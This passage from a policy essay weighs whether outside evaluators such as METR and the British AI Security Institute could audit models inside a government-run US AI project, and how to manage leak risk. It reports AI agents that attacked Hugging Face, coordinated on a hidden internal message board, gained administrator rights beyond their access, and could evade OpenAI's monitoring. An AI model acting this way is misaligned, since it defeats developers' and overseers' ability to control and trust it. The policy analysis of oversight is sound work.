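If the agents had been running in the data centres that Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want for a national project, an air gap would probably have kept their attack from reaching Hugging Face. That is an advantage of the proposed security rules, and outsiders would have had less to investigate. But the agents used an internal server for their message board, which they could also have done behind an air gap.

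Aschenbrenner's project would be the least likely to admit METR afterwards. Transcripts of raw reasoning can reveal how a developer trains its models, and he would restrict knowledge of those methods to very few people. The NSA's testers would already have access, but only to look for ways to break in, whereas METR wanted to know what the agents were trying to do and why. The Harrises would be more open to auditors, and their fast vetting might clear some within weeks. However, if the agents had been working on a secret cyber operation, the counterintelligence team would have a strong reason to refuse the auditors access.

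The audit team Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would probably investigate better than METR did. It could run the model and examine its training, and it would report to a board that could keep the training run stopped. But METR itself would have no right to enter, and the public would learn much less about the episode, perhaps only a few lines in an inspector general's report.

The contracts in the Commission's programme could either require or forbid giving an outside evaluator everything METR had. Ackerman's proposed seizure doesn't settle the question either. Schneier and Sanders want open and transparent models under Congress, so they would have the least reason to refuse, though officials would still have to remove any working attack methods from the transcripts before publishing them.

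METR could join Genesis as a research partner if it passed the vetting, but the Energy Department would not have to invite it to look into an accident. Under the White House accord, an auditor could find out why a company's controls had failed to keep the agents isolated. The accord doesn't require the auditor to investigate the agents' motives, which METR spent most of its time on.

### Could the British institute still test the models?

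Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models because their developers agree to it. In 2025 OpenAI described this as part of working closely with "allied governments". If the American government became the developer, the institute would need that government's consent, probably in a formal agreement.

There is a strong precedent for a British evaluator. Congress amended the atomic energy law in 1958, and the United States and Britain signed a defence agreement under which their weapons scientists still share nuclear designs. American officials also routinely mark intelligence for release to Britain. So secrecy would not rule out British testers if the president wanted them. They would have to work in American facilities or at a British site that met the same security standard. They might be welcome to test for biological and cyber dangers, where both governments gain from the results,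 but still be kept away from training methods.

Aschenbrenner proposes that allied governments coordinate with the Americans on safety, which could include such visits. The Harrises' rules for foreign staff could probably cover them too. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests foreign researchers only for the separate work of verifying a treaty. The Commission didn't address the question. Under Genesis, the president's science adviser is supposed to look for international partners.

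A president couldn't dismiss British evaluators, which would give them an advantage over any American reviewer. But a president could end their access, and a British government that depends on American intelligence might hesitate to object to a training run. It would also need American permission to publish anything based on American secrets. The institute could therefore give both governments a second opinion while telling the public less than it does today.

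### The risk of leaks

One argument against admitting outsiders is that a theft cannot be undone. If China copied the weights or learned the key training methods, the project would lose its lead, and with it the time that Aschenbrenner wants to spend on safety. Evaluators would be attractive targets for spies because they look for weaknesses. A spy who obtained the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring before the repairs could have learned how to make an agent act undetected. Small non-profit groups can't protect themselves as well as an intelligence agency can, and those that work for several developers hold secrets from each one. A supporter of secrecy could add that the project's own audit team can run the same tests without sharing secrets with anyone new.

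The companies share part of this worry, because they fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators mainly because they may also work for competitors. But Reuters reports that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

These are good reasons to refuse remote access, copies of the weights and reports that leave the building, but weaker reasons to refuse a small, cleared team that works on site. Anthropic has admitted six people from METR. If a project with 600 researchers did the same, the number of insiders would rise by 1%, and the evaluators could face the same vetting and door searches as the researchers. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality within the organisation, the strictest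 of which withholds information even from most colleagues. According to Clubic, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

Evaluators can also improve security. The federal testers and the METR and Redwood researchers found weaknesses that OpenAI then fixed, though METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs to the monitoring system. A model, like a spy, might also leak weights from inside the company. According to OpenAI, its agents obtained administrator rights on part of the company's infrastructure that July, so a developer that wants to protect its weights needs to know what its models might do with them.

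An internal team would add no new insiders, but its members would depend on the project for their careers. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals suggests that staff can easily come to fear talking about safety. A project also cannot always make up for a skipped evaluation later, because a model that escaped human control could do harm as permanent as a theft.

Training methods remain the hardest case, because an evaluator who learns one will still know it after leaving. A project could keep the most sensitive methods from most evaluators and show them only to two or three who agreed not to work for another developer for some years. OpenAI's terms already include "cool off periods". If the project had absorbed all the American developers, an evaluator would have no domestic rival to join, and the commercial part of the companies' objection would largely disappear.
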